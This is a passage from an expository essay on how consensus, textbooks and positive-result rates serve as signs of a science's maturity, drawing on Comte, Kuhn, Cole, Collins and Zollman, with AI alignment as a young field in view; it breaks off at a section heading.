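# Consensus, textbooks and agreement rates as signs of scientific maturity

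## What it means to call a science mature

A research field is mature when its members share a body of accepted results and methods on which new work builds. Scientists and sociologists have long judged maturity by outward signs: whether the field has standard textbooks, whether its members agree, and how often its papers report support for the hypotheses they test. A field without a shared base is immature whatever its age, but a young field may have had too little time to develop one. An outsider can rarely tell from a single look whether a field without textbooks and agreed methods is failing or merely new, because a ten-year-old field that will develop a shared base and one that never will may have equally few textbooks.

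AI alignment is a current case. It is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, rather than a goal that arose by accident in training or from a badly worded instruction. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. A few small groups took up the problem in the 2000s, but alignment has been an organised field only since the mid-2010s, when most of the research began and the name came into common use. The field has few textbooks and few methods that all its members share.

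### Comte's order of the sciences

The claim that sciences mature in a definite order goes back to Auguste Comte (1798–1857), the French founder of positivism, which held that science should look for the laws governing phenomena and stop looking for their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte* records that his *Course on Positive Philosophy* appeared in six volumes between 1830 and 1842, and that Harriet Martineau published a condensed English translation in 1853.

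Comte noted in *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte* that six sciences can be arranged in 720 different orders, and he wanted to find the one rational order. He started with the simplest phenomena, which are also the most general, because whatever occurs in the most cases depends least on the details of any one case. Each science then rests on the laws of the science before it. Chemical reactions, for example, obey the physical laws of weight, heat and electricity but add something of their own. Societies are subject to the biological laws that govern their members, but they are also shaped by the influence that individuals and generations have on one another. The resulting order is mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, physiology and social physics, which Comte later renamed sociology.

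Comte believed that the sciences had developed in roughly this order. The simple ones came first and advanced best, partly because their subjects are remote enough from human affairs for people to study them calmly. He also thought that a science's place in the order showed its degree of perfection, meaning how precise its knowledge was and how clearly its parts were related. He distinguished precision from certainty. The statement that a triangle's angles add up to three right angles is precise but absurd, while the statement that everyone will die is certain but doesn't specify when. A science low in the order can therefore contain knowledge that is imprecise but certain.

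The backwardness of social science did not trouble Comte much. He thought it had to come last because its subject was the most complicated and depended on all the others, and he found it absurd to expect a new science to arrive complete. He made no such allowance for psychology, by which he meant the study of the mind by introspection. After two thousand years, he wrote, its followers had not established one proposition to their own satisfaction and were still divided into rival schools that disputed the elements of their doctrine. He blamed introspection itself, arguing that a mind cannot observe its own reasoning because it would have to stop reasoning to do so, leaving nothing to observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill, who otherwise admired Comte, objected to his leaving psychology out of the sciences.

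### Hard and soft sciences

The words "hard" and "soft" entered the discussion about a century later. In *Hard science, soft science*, a history of the two terms, Shapin (2022) found one of the earliest uses in a 1945 speech by Gano Dunn, an American industrial engineer. Dunn called the mathematical, physical and biological sciences hard because they predict results exactly, and anthropology, psychology, sociology, economics and history soft because they predict poorly. He expected the soft sciences to harden in time, as other sciences had.

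The terms "hard science" and "soft science" were rare in print before about 1960 and peaked around the 1990s. Shapin argues that they spread less through philosophy than through disputes over funding, especially over whether the National Science Foundation, the American agency founded in 1950 to support basic research, should pay for social science. The labels thus implied a judgement of worth from early on, but the people who used them shared no common test. Some meant prediction, while others meant numbers, controlled experiments, reproducible findings, fast progress or consensus. Fanelli (2019), in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, likewise noted that "soft science" has no precise definition and that most people hear it as an insult.

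The American sociologist Norman Storer tried to define "hard" and "soft" science in a talk to a meeting of medical librarians in 1966, published the following year. For Storer, a science is hard to the extent that it organises its knowledge rigorously, and the rigour comes mainly from mathematics. Mathematical statements tie results tightly together, so errors and irrelevances are easy to find. Researchers can then judge a new contribution by rules they all accept and give credit where it is due. They also deal with one another more coldly, since any colleague may expose a mistake. In a soft science the rules are looser, and researchers also consider such things as practical relevance, an elegant style or a surprising conclusion.

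Storer supported this by counting tables, graphs and equations in leading journals. He also checked whether the journals gave authors' first names in full or only as initials, which he took as a mark of impersonality. Shapin reports that initials were more common in the hard journals and that the disciplines formed a continuum, with botany, zoology and economics in the middle as "medium-hard". Initials are weak evidence, since a journal's house style can determine which form appears. Equations are a problematic sign too, because researchers can fill a paper with them without agreeing any more than before. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski complained in 1972 about such "ultra-sophisticated quantitative methods" in his own discipline.

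Later writers made agreement itself central. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, observe that the many definitions of hardness converge on consensus. Scholars in an ideal science share a background of theories, facts and methods, which lets them agree, usually after debate and further evidence, on what a new finding is worth. The modern hierarchy of the sciences is the claim that this ability declines from the physical through the biological to the social sciences. One rival view is that there is a simple divide between the natural sciences and the study of human beings, with no gradation between them. Another is that disciplines produce such different kinds of knowledge that nobody can rank them. Chester Barnard, who chaired the National Science Foundation's board in the early 1950s, leaned towards this last view, regarding the social sciences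 as different in kind from physics and not as a failed version of it.

### Core and frontier

The sociologist Stephen Cole thought that rankings of whole disciplines did not distinguish between two kinds of knowledge, the core and the research frontier. In *Making Science*, Cole (1992) defines the core as the contributions that have passed evaluation and that everyone accepts as true and important. The research frontier is all the work still under evaluation. Thousands of contributions appear every year, and by Cole's account only a handful reach the core. The core is close to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, the achievements and commitments that a scientific community shares and works from.

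Research on the causes of cancer contains both settled and contested claims. The claim that smoking causes cancer belongs to the core, and a medical textbook can state it without argument. *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), a study of how scientific disputes close, counted it as an established fact, along with the finding that coffee does not cause cancer. The suspected link between mobile phones and cancer was still contested at the time. Epidemiologists studied all three questions with broadly similar methods, so settled and unsettled questions existed within a single discipline.

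Comparing physics textbooks with current sociology papers means comparing one field's core of settled knowledge with another's research frontier. In 1983, Cole compared frontiers with frontiers and reported no systematic difference in agreement between the sciences at the top of the hierarchy and those at the bottom. If he was right, disputes over current work are normal in every science and are only more visible in a young field because it has little core. A better sign of such a field's maturity is whether work enters the core over time. Cole later asked why so little had done so in sociology.

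### What "agreement" can mean

Writers on maturity use the word "agreement" for three things. The first is agreement among researchers about what is true, which problems matter or how good a paper is. The second is agreement between experiments, when a repeat of a study gives the same result as the original. The third is agreement between results and the hypothesis under test. The positive-result rate measures this third kind as the share of hypothesis-testing papers that report support for the hypothesis.

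Agreement among experiments, agreement between experiments and a hypothesis, and agreement among researchers do not always occur together. Suppose ten laboratories test whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and all ten find no effect. Their results agree with one another but not with the hypothesis, and researchers may still split into those who give up on the drug and those who think the dose was too low. Now suppose thirty laboratories run the test, ten find an effect by chance, and only those ten publish. Every published result supports the hypothesis, and most readers believe the drug works until someone repeats the test with more patients and finds no effect.

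Agreement with the hypothesis is the hardest of the three to interpret as a sign of maturity. A field may confirm most of its hypotheses because its theories predict well, because its tests are lenient, or because its journals reject negative findings. *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) reports that confirmation is more common in the softer sciences. A high rate of confirmation therefore cannot be used as a measure of agreement among researchers or of successful repetition.

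### Why agreement may be low

The most charitable explanation for disagreement in a field is that little time has passed. Researchers settle questions by argument and further evidence, and both take years. Dunn and Storer took this optimistic view of the soft sciences. A field's age is only a rough measure of how much work it has done, though, since a field with twenty members does far less in a decade than one with two thousand.

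Another explanation is that the subject itself is harder to study. Fanelli and Glänzel describe a system as more complex when it has more elements, of more kinds, with more interactions among them, and when it is harder to separate from its surroundings. Researchers who study such systems struggle to isolate what they want to measure, and what they study varies more across places and periods. They often have to observe where a physicist would experiment, they attempt fewer replications and succeed in fewer, and their money and effort are spread thinly over many questions. Cole added that social phenomena change, so a correct finding may stop being correct. He also thought that ideology and interest sway the judgement of social scientists more, which is a separate problem from complexity, though the two often occur together.

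The harshest explanation for a field's slow progress is that its approach does not work. Comte held this view of introspective psychology, and the biophysicist John Platt held it in 1964 of the sciences he saw falling behind. Platt argued that successful fields use what he called strong inference. Their researchers think up several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment that will exclude at least one, run it carefully enough to get a clean result, and repeat the procedure on the hypotheses that survive. He denied that subject matter, researchers' talent or funding explained the difference between fields. The sociologist Randall Collins later gave a version based on equipment, arguing that the social sciences lack research technologies that create new phenomena to study.

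Shapin points out that Platt had no plausible account of why some fields had not already adopted such a simple recipe. Platt's model was molecular biology, and molecules are easier to isolate than ecosystems or societies, so the field's success could come from its easier subject as well as from good method. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* concedes that the social and behavioural sciences have made much less progress towards precise theories and effective treatments, but notes that many of their researchers spent over half a century copying the methods of the physical sciences. If method were the only problem, that should have narrowed the gap more than it did.

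The three explanations lead to different expectations about change over time.

| Explanation | What should happen to agreement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Little time has passed | It rises as evidence accumulates, and settled questions enter the core | Decades of steady work without growth in the core |
| The subject is complex | It rises slowly or levels off, and stays below that of simpler fields at the same age | Early and lasting agreement in a field with an equally complex subject |
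| The approach does not work | It stays low however long the work goes on, then rises after a change of method | Steady growth in the core under the old methods |

Evidence from a single year can do little to show whether a field's low agreement comes from its youth or its complexity. If Comte was right that complex sciences start late, the most complex fields are also among the youngest, so low agreement in them fits both explanations equally well. A better test follows one field for decades or compares fields at the same age. Comte had good grounds for ruling out youth as the trouble with psychology, since its schools had quarrelled for two thousand years. But the mind is also very complex, so he needed his separate argument about introspection to blame the method.

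A rise in agreement among researchers is not enough either, since dissenters may leave or lose their funding. Real growth in the core should also produce experimental results that other people can repeat.

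## Kuhn on textbooks and normal science, and rival accounts of agreement

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, traced his theory to the academic year 1958–59, which he spent at a research centre among social scientists. Their open disagreement about which problems and methods were legitimate surprised him, since he had trained as a physicist. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions, yet astronomers, physicists, chemists and biologists seldom argued about fundamentals, while psychologists and sociologists seemed to do so constantly. He explained the difference by paradigms, a word he at first used only for achievements that everyone in a community takes as models for further research.

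### Rival schools and a first shared achievement

Before the end of the seventeenth century, there was no generally accepted view of the nature of light. Some schools held that light consisted of particles coming from objects. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, or an interaction between that medium and something the eye gave off. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn wrote that each school stressed the optical effects its own theory explained best, and patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later. Writers on optics could take no common beliefs for granted, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Each also chose his experiments freely, since there was no standard set of effects that everyone had to explain. Kuhn regarded these people as scientists, and Newton drew on their discoveries, but Kuhn thought their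 combined work amounted to something less than science.

Newton's theory that light consists of particles was the first paradigm in optics that nearly everyone accepted. Physicists replaced it with a wave theory in the nineteenth century and with a theory of photons in the twentieth. Researchers in a mature field can therefore change their minds about something as basic as what light is. Kuhn thought the difference after Newton was that most researchers held the same view at the same time.

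The study of electricity went through a similar stage later. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were leading experimenters, although most of them read one another's work. One group treated attraction as fundamental, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental but had just as much trouble with conduction. A third thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, which left many attractions and repulsions hard to explain.

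The fluid theory gave several experimenters the idea of bottling electricity. In the 1740s at least two of them independently produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than anything else to win other researchers over to his theory, even though he could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn concluded that to become a paradigm, a theory must seem better than its competitors and leave its new followers plenty of problems to work on. It does not have to explain all the facts, and he held that no theory ever does.

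Kuhn argued that without a paradigm, researchers cannot tell which facts matter, so they collect whatever is easy to find. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again. Researchers at first took this for a mechanical effect and only later recognised it as electrical repulsion. Franklin's followers knew which experiments were worth doing and built special equipment to do them in much more detail.

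The older schools then faded. Some of their members converted, and the profession ignored the rest. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrical researcher in continental Europe, lived to be almost the last member of his school. Kuhn dated the change to between 1740 and 1780. Optics had taken far longer, since its schools went back to antiquity. The time fields take to reach agreement varies so much that a field's age alone cannot show whether it is late in doing so.

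Kuhn also allowed for exceptions, since a young field can inherit part of its shared base from the fields it grew out of. Biochemistry, for example, grew out of mature specialties and so never went through a long period of competing schools.

### Textbooks, short papers and puzzles

Once researchers share a paradigm, they can leave its foundations to textbooks and begin where the textbook stops. Franklin and Darwin published books that any interested person could read, but their successors wrote short articles for colleagues who already knew the basics, and outsiders could no longer follow. Kuhn dates this shift to antiquity in mathematics and astronomy, and to before 1800 in electricity. He remarked that a scientist who writes a book today is more likely to harm his professional reputation than to improve it. A field usually gains specialist journals, learned societies and a place in the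 university curriculum at about the same time as it shifts to articles.

Kuhn called research of this kind normal science, and in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* he compared it to doing jigsaws. A puzzle has a solution, and there are rules about what counts as one. A jigsaw made of pieces from two different boxes may have no solution, so it doesn't test skill. Kuhn thought the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, were often like the mixed jigsaw. In normal science, by contrast, researchers often know roughly what answer to expect, and the challenge is to find a way of reaching it.

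The Moon's orbit shows how the rules work. For much of the eighteenth century, mathematicians failed to derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Most kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully.

Kuhn gave several reasons why normal science moves quickly. Its practitioners do not have to defend their first principles, and they write for colleagues who judge work by the same standards. They can also choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Kuhn noted that social scientists more often defend their choice of topic, such as the effects of racial discrimination or the causes of the business cycle, by its importance to society. The freedom to choose solvable problems makes speed a weaker sign of maturity, because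 a field may advance quickly either because its methods are powerful or because its members avoid the hardest questions.

Some of the apparent difference in progress also depends on who is judging it. Kuhn observed that every school makes progress by its own standards. A philosopher who refines Kant's ethics, for example, advances the work of everyone who shares Kant's premises. People who say that philosophy makes no progress point out that there are still Aristotelians, but Aristotelianism itself may have developed a good deal. In a field without competing schools, nobody inside the field questions whether its results count as progress.

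### How students learn from exemplars

Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, or f = ma. A student can easily memorise this formula and still be unable to use it, because it takes different forms in different problems and doesn't itself show which form to use. For a falling stone, it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen and t the time. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). For a pair of linked springs, it becomes two equations, and for a gyroscope, it is hard to recognise.

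In his 1969 postscript to the book, Kuhn argued that students learn this from exemplars, the solved problems they meet in lectures, laboratories and end-of-chapter exercises. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems. They get past this difficulty by seeing that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Researchers solve problems in much the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum.

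According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and sets the standard for judging a solution. It can also lead people with different training to answer the same question differently. Kuhn reported that an investigator asked an eminent chemist and a distinguished physicist whether a single atom of helium was a molecule, and both answered without hesitation. The chemist said it was, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, while the physicist said it was not, because it has no molecular spectrum.

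When Kuhn was writing, science students relied mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate school, and a physics student had no need to read Newton or Einstein. Students of history, philosophy and social science read original works early and met several incompatible solutions to the same problem, which they had to weigh for themselves. Kuhn thought scientific training was narrow and rigid, perhaps more so than any other except training in orthodox theology, but extremely effective at producing people who could solve puzzles.

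Kuhn also thought that textbooks gave scientists a false picture of their own past. After every revolution, textbooks have to be rewritten, and their authors keep only the history that leads up to the present view. Even Newton rewrote history in this way when he credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a body's motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo hardly mentioned forces in his work on falling bodies. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, but Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition in order to argue that elements don't exist. Such textbooks make a science appear to have grown by adding one fact to another. An outsider who reads them will underestimate how long the field was divided, and may then judge a young field harshly for quarrels that older fields had too.

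### The revision of 1969

Kuhn's original account was circular because he defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. In the postscript he proposed finding the communities first, by looking at which scientists attend the same conferences, exchange drafts and cite each other. He expected these communities to have about a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer. Later attempts to detect paradigms in the text of papers take a related approach.

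This led him to withdraw a well-known part of his theory. Each of the competing schools, viewed as a community, has a paradigm of its own. The term "pre-paradigm", which some alignment researchers now apply to their own field, is therefore misleading if it suggests that researchers in such a field share nothing. Kuhn now said that a field matures when it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and assures capable researchers that they will succeed. He added that people who take comfort in finding that their field has paradigms may think they lose something by his revision.

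He also divided what a community shares into several parts: formulas such as f = ma, values such as accuracy and simplicity, exemplars, and usually some models of how things work. Members need not agree about all of this. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century used John Dalton's rules for how elements combine while disagreeing, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed. Scientists who all prize simplicity often disagree about which theory is simpler. A mature field, on Kuhn's account, is thus less unanimous than many readers have supposed, and someone who surveyed those chemists about atoms could easily have mistaken their science for an immature one.

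Kuhn set out the conditions for maturity most precisely in "Reflections on my Critics", published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. The field must produce concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena, and these must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. The methods of prediction must rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them. The improvements must be difficult enough to demand great talent. Ptolemaic astronomers met the condition of consistent success because they could predict the positions of the planets within a known margin of error. Astrologers also made predictions, but with few exceptions they could not say in advance which ones would come true.

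Neither textbooks nor agreement appears among these conditions. In the same essay, Kuhn said he had no therapy for turning a "proto-science" into a science and did not expect anyone to find one. He called it a bad misreading to think that social scientists could raise the standing of their field by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. Maturity, he wrote, "comes most surely to those who know how to wait." He believed that many fields would mature, but he gave no way of telling in advance which ones.

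### Whether textbooks cause agreement

The dates in Kuhn's examples suggest that textbooks did not create the first agreement in the older sciences. By his account, textbooks became popular only in the early nineteenth century. Before then, classics such as Newton's *Principia* and *Opticks*, Franklin's book on electricity and Antoine Lavoisier's on chemistry served much the same purpose by defining legitimate problems and methods for later researchers. The achievement came first and the agreement followed, and in optics about a century passed before textbooks became the usual way of teaching either.

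Textbooks seem to preserve agreement once it exists. Students who learn one set of exemplars and never encounter the alternatives will mostly work in the same way, and they will later train others. Textbooks in a mature science thus result from one generation's agreement and help produce the next generation's. Kuhn claimed only that a growing reliance on "textbooks or their equivalent" always accompanies a field's first paradigm. This claim is hard to refute because almost any influential book, set of lectures or laboratory manual might count as an equivalent.

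Textbooks can be a misleading sign of maturity. A newly mature field may still teach from a classic work or research papers because nobody has written a textbook yet. A field may also have textbooks without any achievement of the kind Kuhn described, as his comparison with theology implies. He noticed that the trappings of a specialty, such as journals and societies, had recently acquired a prestige of their own. Researchers who want that prestige can found a journal or publish an introduction to their field before they have solved any problem in a way that others will copy.

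Kuhn's evidence cannot show how common such cases are, because he limited the book to the physical sciences and drew his main examples from fields that eventually succeeded. Measuring how well textbooks predict maturity would also require counting the fields that produced textbooks and stayed divided. It would be more informative to check whether a textbook's exercises contain solved problems that researchers use as models in new work.

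### Research technology and rapid discovery

The sociologist Randall Collins thought that the social sciences lacked research technology, and he used the same idea to explain agreement in the natural sciences. He argued that since about the seventeenth century, European scientists have made discoveries quickly at the frontier and come to agree on earlier results. He attributed this to a new practice in which scientists passed on lines of instruments, each of which they could adjust and modify to make the next. A modified instrument often produces phenomena that nobody has seen before. Researchers then gain more prestige by pursuing those phenomena than by arguing over how to interpret old ones, so the old disputes lapse. Collins ruled out empirical research as the cause because people had observed and experimented long before the seventeenth century without the same effect.

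Kuhn thought scientists make rapid progress because they have stopped arguing about fundamentals, whereas Collins thought they stop arguing because there is so much to discover. Collins expected the social sciences never to reach much agreement unless they acquired a line of instruments of their own. In his view, they already had data and a proper scientific method, and ideological controversy was not their basic problem. He saw possible beginnings of such instruments in the detailed study of face-to-face interaction and in artificial intelligence.

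The history of electricity gives some support to each of them. The Leyden jar was a new device with striking effects, and electrical researchers united around an explanation of it, much as Collins would expect. But its inventors were looking for a way to bottle electricity because they already believed it was a fluid. Attempts to measure electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances, which gave no simple or consistent result, are harder for Collins to explain. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb succeeded with an apparatus he designed to measure the force between two points, and he looked for that force because the theory of his day held that electrical particles act on one another at a distance. Instruments may speed up agreement, but researchers still need some shared idea of what to measure, or powerful new equipment may only give them more facts to disagree about.

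Collins did not regard agreement as the natural goal of all intellectual work. Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, drew on a comparative history of philosophers in ancient Greece, India, the medieval Islamic world and the modern West. He found stagnation when a single position dominated. Creative periods almost always had at least two notable rival positions and usually three or more, but rarely as many as six. He called this limited range the "law of small numbers". People can pay attention to only a few positions at once, so additional schools fail to recruit students and die out.

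Collins also found that schools tend to split when gaining support and merge when losing it, so growing unity can be a sign of decline. In medieval India, as Buddhist monastic universities lost their patrons, Buddhist philosophers combined older rival doctrines into a sophisticated synthesis, while the more successful Hindu schools kept dividing. Collins applied the law to philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences, but left open how far natural scientists had reached agreement and why. He counted only positions notable enough for historians to record, so the small numbers may partly reflect how many names later readers can remember.

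### Agreement enforced by gatekeepers

A field's leaders can also bring about agreement by deciding who gets published and hired. In 1993 Jeffrey Pfeffer, an organisation theorist at Stanford, complained that his discipline tolerated too many theories and methods, and argued that fields with more agreement competed better for money and influence. He thought such agreement depended partly on power. In his view, the elite in economics had enforced common standards through journals and appointments, and organisation researchers would have to consider doing something similar.

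John Van Maanen, who studied organisations through ethnography, replied angrily in 1995. He thought Pfeffer's programme would hand the field to a small group sure of its own methods and drive out unconventional work that might prove valuable. He also argued that theories persuade through good writing and a distinctive style as well as logic and evidence, and that no authority can standardise writing and style without loss.

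Pfeffer's proposal would have benefits, since common methods make results easier to compare and outsiders are more willing to fund people who appear to know what they are doing. But it resembles the one that Kuhn had called a misreading of his work. Kuhn had also noticed that economists argued less than other social scientists about whether their field was a science, and asked whether this was because they agreed about economics. Enforcement can reduce argument in the same way, even without the solved problems that Kuhn thought should underlie agreement.

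Kuhn's account also includes some coercion. The winners of a scientific revolution write the textbooks, and the profession stops listening to those who hold out. Kuhn acknowledged that this invited comparison with the rewritten history in George Orwell's *1984*, which he thought not wholly inappropriate. He argued in defence that a trained scientific community chooses between rival theories, mainly by the problems they solve. If heads of state or the general public chose instead, he wrote, the result might be a revolution, but not a scientific one. This defence is weaker when a few members of the community control most of its jobs and journals.

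Social pressure may not even produce agreement. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) describes a mathematical model in which scientists prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbours do. This preference competes with their beliefs about which action works better. The outcome depends on who is connected to whom, and in some versions the community splits permanently into groups that differ in both belief and behaviour, because scientists conform to their neighbours and not to the field as a whole.

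### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Philosophers have tried to state when a field's agreement gives outsiders a reason to believe its claims. Aviezer Tucker argued that it does when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. This requires that nobody forced the field's members to agree, that their backgrounds are too varied for a common interest or prejudice to explain the agreement, and that there are enough of them to make coincidence unlikely. If a hundred researchers from hostile countries and competing firms accept the same result, the most plausible explanation is that they all have good evidence for it.

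Boaz Miller put more weight on the evidence. He looked for a socially diverse group whose agreement appears to rest on several independent kinds of evidence. Its members also had to mean the same thing by their words and apply the same basic standards of evidence. The chemist and the physicist who disagreed about helium would fail this last test, and so would two researchers who accepted the same sentence but understood it differently.

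These conditions partly conflict with Kuhn's picture of scientific training. If a field's members all learned from the same few textbooks, they are less varied than one would expect from their number, and some of their agreement may reflect their education. Textbooks then help to produce agreement, so the two are not separate signs of maturity. But such an education also provides the common meanings and standards that Miller requires. A field needs enough common training for its members to understand one another, and enough variety in their backgrounds and methods for their agreement to be informative.

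### Progress without agreement

Some philosophers denied that science needs long periods of agreement. Karl Popper thought that scientists should always be trying to refute their theories and invent alternatives. In the volume Lakatos and Musgrave edited, Paul Feyerabend argued that criticism and puzzle-solving go on together in every period, rather than alternating as Kuhn had described. Most scientists at any moment are solving puzzles, so the critics are easy to overlook until they succeed. Feyerabend pointed out that in Kuhn's own account, rival theories appear before a revolution begins, so someone must have been working on them during what Kuhn called normal science.

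Kuhn replied that he and Popper differed mainly over strategy. He thought criticism of fundamentals was best kept for when normal science ran into serious trouble. Philosophers constantly criticise one another's foundations, and so did researchers on electricity before Franklin, but neither group made the steady progress of a mature science. These examples show that criticism is not enough for rapid progress, but they do not show that a mature field would slow down if more of its members worked on alternatives.

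In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Miriam Solomon made the most direct case against agreement as a goal. She argued that a field does well when researchers spread their effort over its theories in proportion to each theory's empirical success. In the decades before geologists accepted continental drift, the theory of drift and its rivals each explained some observations that the others did not. Solomon thought the geologists were right to disagree, even though many of them chose sides for poor personal reasons. In her view, agreement is appropriate only when one theory has all the successes, and this happens less often than scientists suppose. By this standard, a divided field may be healthy, but it is in trouble if any camp keeps its members for years without producing results.

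Kuhn came close to Solomon's point in his remarks on crises. Scientists who share the same values still differ about when a theory has failed badly enough to abandon, and he thought these differences might save the profession by spreading the risk. If everyone abandoned a theory at the first serious anomaly, nobody would be left to show that it could explain the anomaly after all, as it usually can, but there would be no revolutions unless some scientists were willing to give up on the old theory.

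### Zollman's model of early agreement

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to study how sharing results affects this spread of risk. His model, taken from two economists, resembles a gambler's choice between two slot machines, which mathematicians call a bandit problem. Researchers can use an established method, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. In each round they use the method they currently think is better, observe how often it works, and share the result with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then updates their beliefs using the rules of probability. They learn more about the new method only if someone is using it.

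An example shows how well-informed researchers can go wrong. Suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients. Three doctors know that a new one cures either 40% or 60%, and in fact it cures 60%. They start out 60%, 70% and 90% confident that the new treatment is better, so each tries it on ten patients. By bad luck, each cures only four. That result is 2.25 times as likely if the new treatment cures 40% than if it cures 60%, so each doctor's confidence falls.

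| Confidence at the start | After seeing only their own 10 patients | After seeing all 30 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 12% |
| 70% | 51% | 17% |
| 90% | 80% | 44% |

If the doctors do not share their results, two of them are still more than 50% confident and continue with the new treatment. They will probably learn from further patients that it works. If they share everything, all three fall below 50% and return to the old treatment. They now agree and have used all the available evidence correctly, but they are wrong, and because nobody is trying the new treatment, no further evidence will correct them. The opposite mistake tends to get corrected, because doctors who wrongly adopt a bad new treatment go on using it and see it fail.

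Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. When all the researchers could see one another's results, they agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often. When each saw only a few neighbours' results, some kept testing the better method for longer, and the community was more likely to adopt it in the end. Good communication can therefore lead honest researchers to agree quickly on the wrong method, even without pressure from gatekeepers.

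Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2015) found that the benefit of having fewer links disappears under many other settings of the model. It matters most when the two methods are hard to tell apart and each researcher has little data. In the example of the doctors, for instance, a treatment that cures 60% of patients will cure fewer than half of them about one time in ten if there are 30 patients in total. With 300 patients this happens less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors would lose almost nothing by sharing their results. Rosenstock and her co-authors therefore advised against using the model to justify reducing communication among real scientists.

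In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) used two models to test the common belief that bringing people with different opinions together helps them reach both agreement and the truth. More contact only sometimes did both. Reviewing the field, Zollman (2025) concluded that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe. Somebody judging a young field would have to find out how much evidence its members had collected before they dropped the alternatives, and whether anyone is still testing those alternatives.

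## What studies and histories of textbooks show

An introductory textbook is a good place to look for a field's core, because its author has to decide what every student should learn. Sociologists and psychologists have compared textbooks by counting the works their authors cite, the terms they define and the theories they name. The history of textbooks provides a check on these counts, because textbook writers in some fields confidently taught theories that turned out to be wrong.

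### References in physics and sociology textbooks

Cole (1983), in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?*, compared introductory textbooks and found large differences between the natural and social sciences. His later essay in *What's Wrong with Sociology?* gives the main contrasts. A physics textbook had about 100 references, mostly to older work, while a sociology textbook usually had more than 800, the great majority of them recent. The physics textbooks overlapped heavily and had hardly changed in 20 years, whereas the sociology textbooks overlapped less and had changed a good deal. Cole concluded that physics textbooks cover the core of their field while sociology textbooks cover the research frontier, because sociology has almost no core.

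The number of references in a textbook depends heavily on custom, since a physicist can teach f = ma without citing Newton. Korom (2018), in *Does scientific eminence endure?*, studied 30 leading textbooks, five from the 1970s and five from the 2010s in each of economics, psychology and sociology. The average psychology textbook named about 600 scholars in its index in the 1970s and almost 3,500 in the 2010s, although its length stayed the same. Psychology is unlikely to have lost most of its core in those forty years. Economics textbooks named fewer than 500 scholars in both periods because their authors tend to explain models without saying who invented them. Economics resembles physics on this measure, but the resemblance may only be in style.

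The age of a textbook's references is a poor measure for young fields. A field that began fifty years ago has no two-hundred-year-old results to cite, so its textbooks will look unsettled even if everyone accepts what is in them. Overlap between textbooks is a fairer test because researchers can measure it as soon as a field has two textbooks.

Korom measured overlap by treating each textbook author as a judge who rates scholars by the number of pages on which they appear. On scales where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no result in any discipline or period was higher than 0.09, and several were below zero. The results were this low partly because he kept only scholars who appeared in at least two of the five books and on a minimum number of pages, which removed the many people whom most authors had agreed to leave out. His charts of the same data show a small group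 in each discipline whom all the authors cited heavily. Most of the disagreement was about the scholars in the middle.

Of the most cited scholars in the 1970s textbooks, 35% were still among the most cited in the 2010s in economics, 29% in sociology and 17% in psychology. Sociology retained more than psychology because its textbooks kept citing founders such as Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim. Only two of its most cited scholars in the 2010s were born after 1950, compared with 22 in psychology. How long scholars stay among the most cited is therefore a poor measure of whether results last, since a discipline can discuss Marx for a century without settling whether he was right. Even the list of classic authors changes. *Toward a historical sociology of canonization* traced these changes across about 670 editions of student books on sociological theory, published in English, German and French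 between 1950 and 2020.

### Shared concepts in sociology and psychology textbooks

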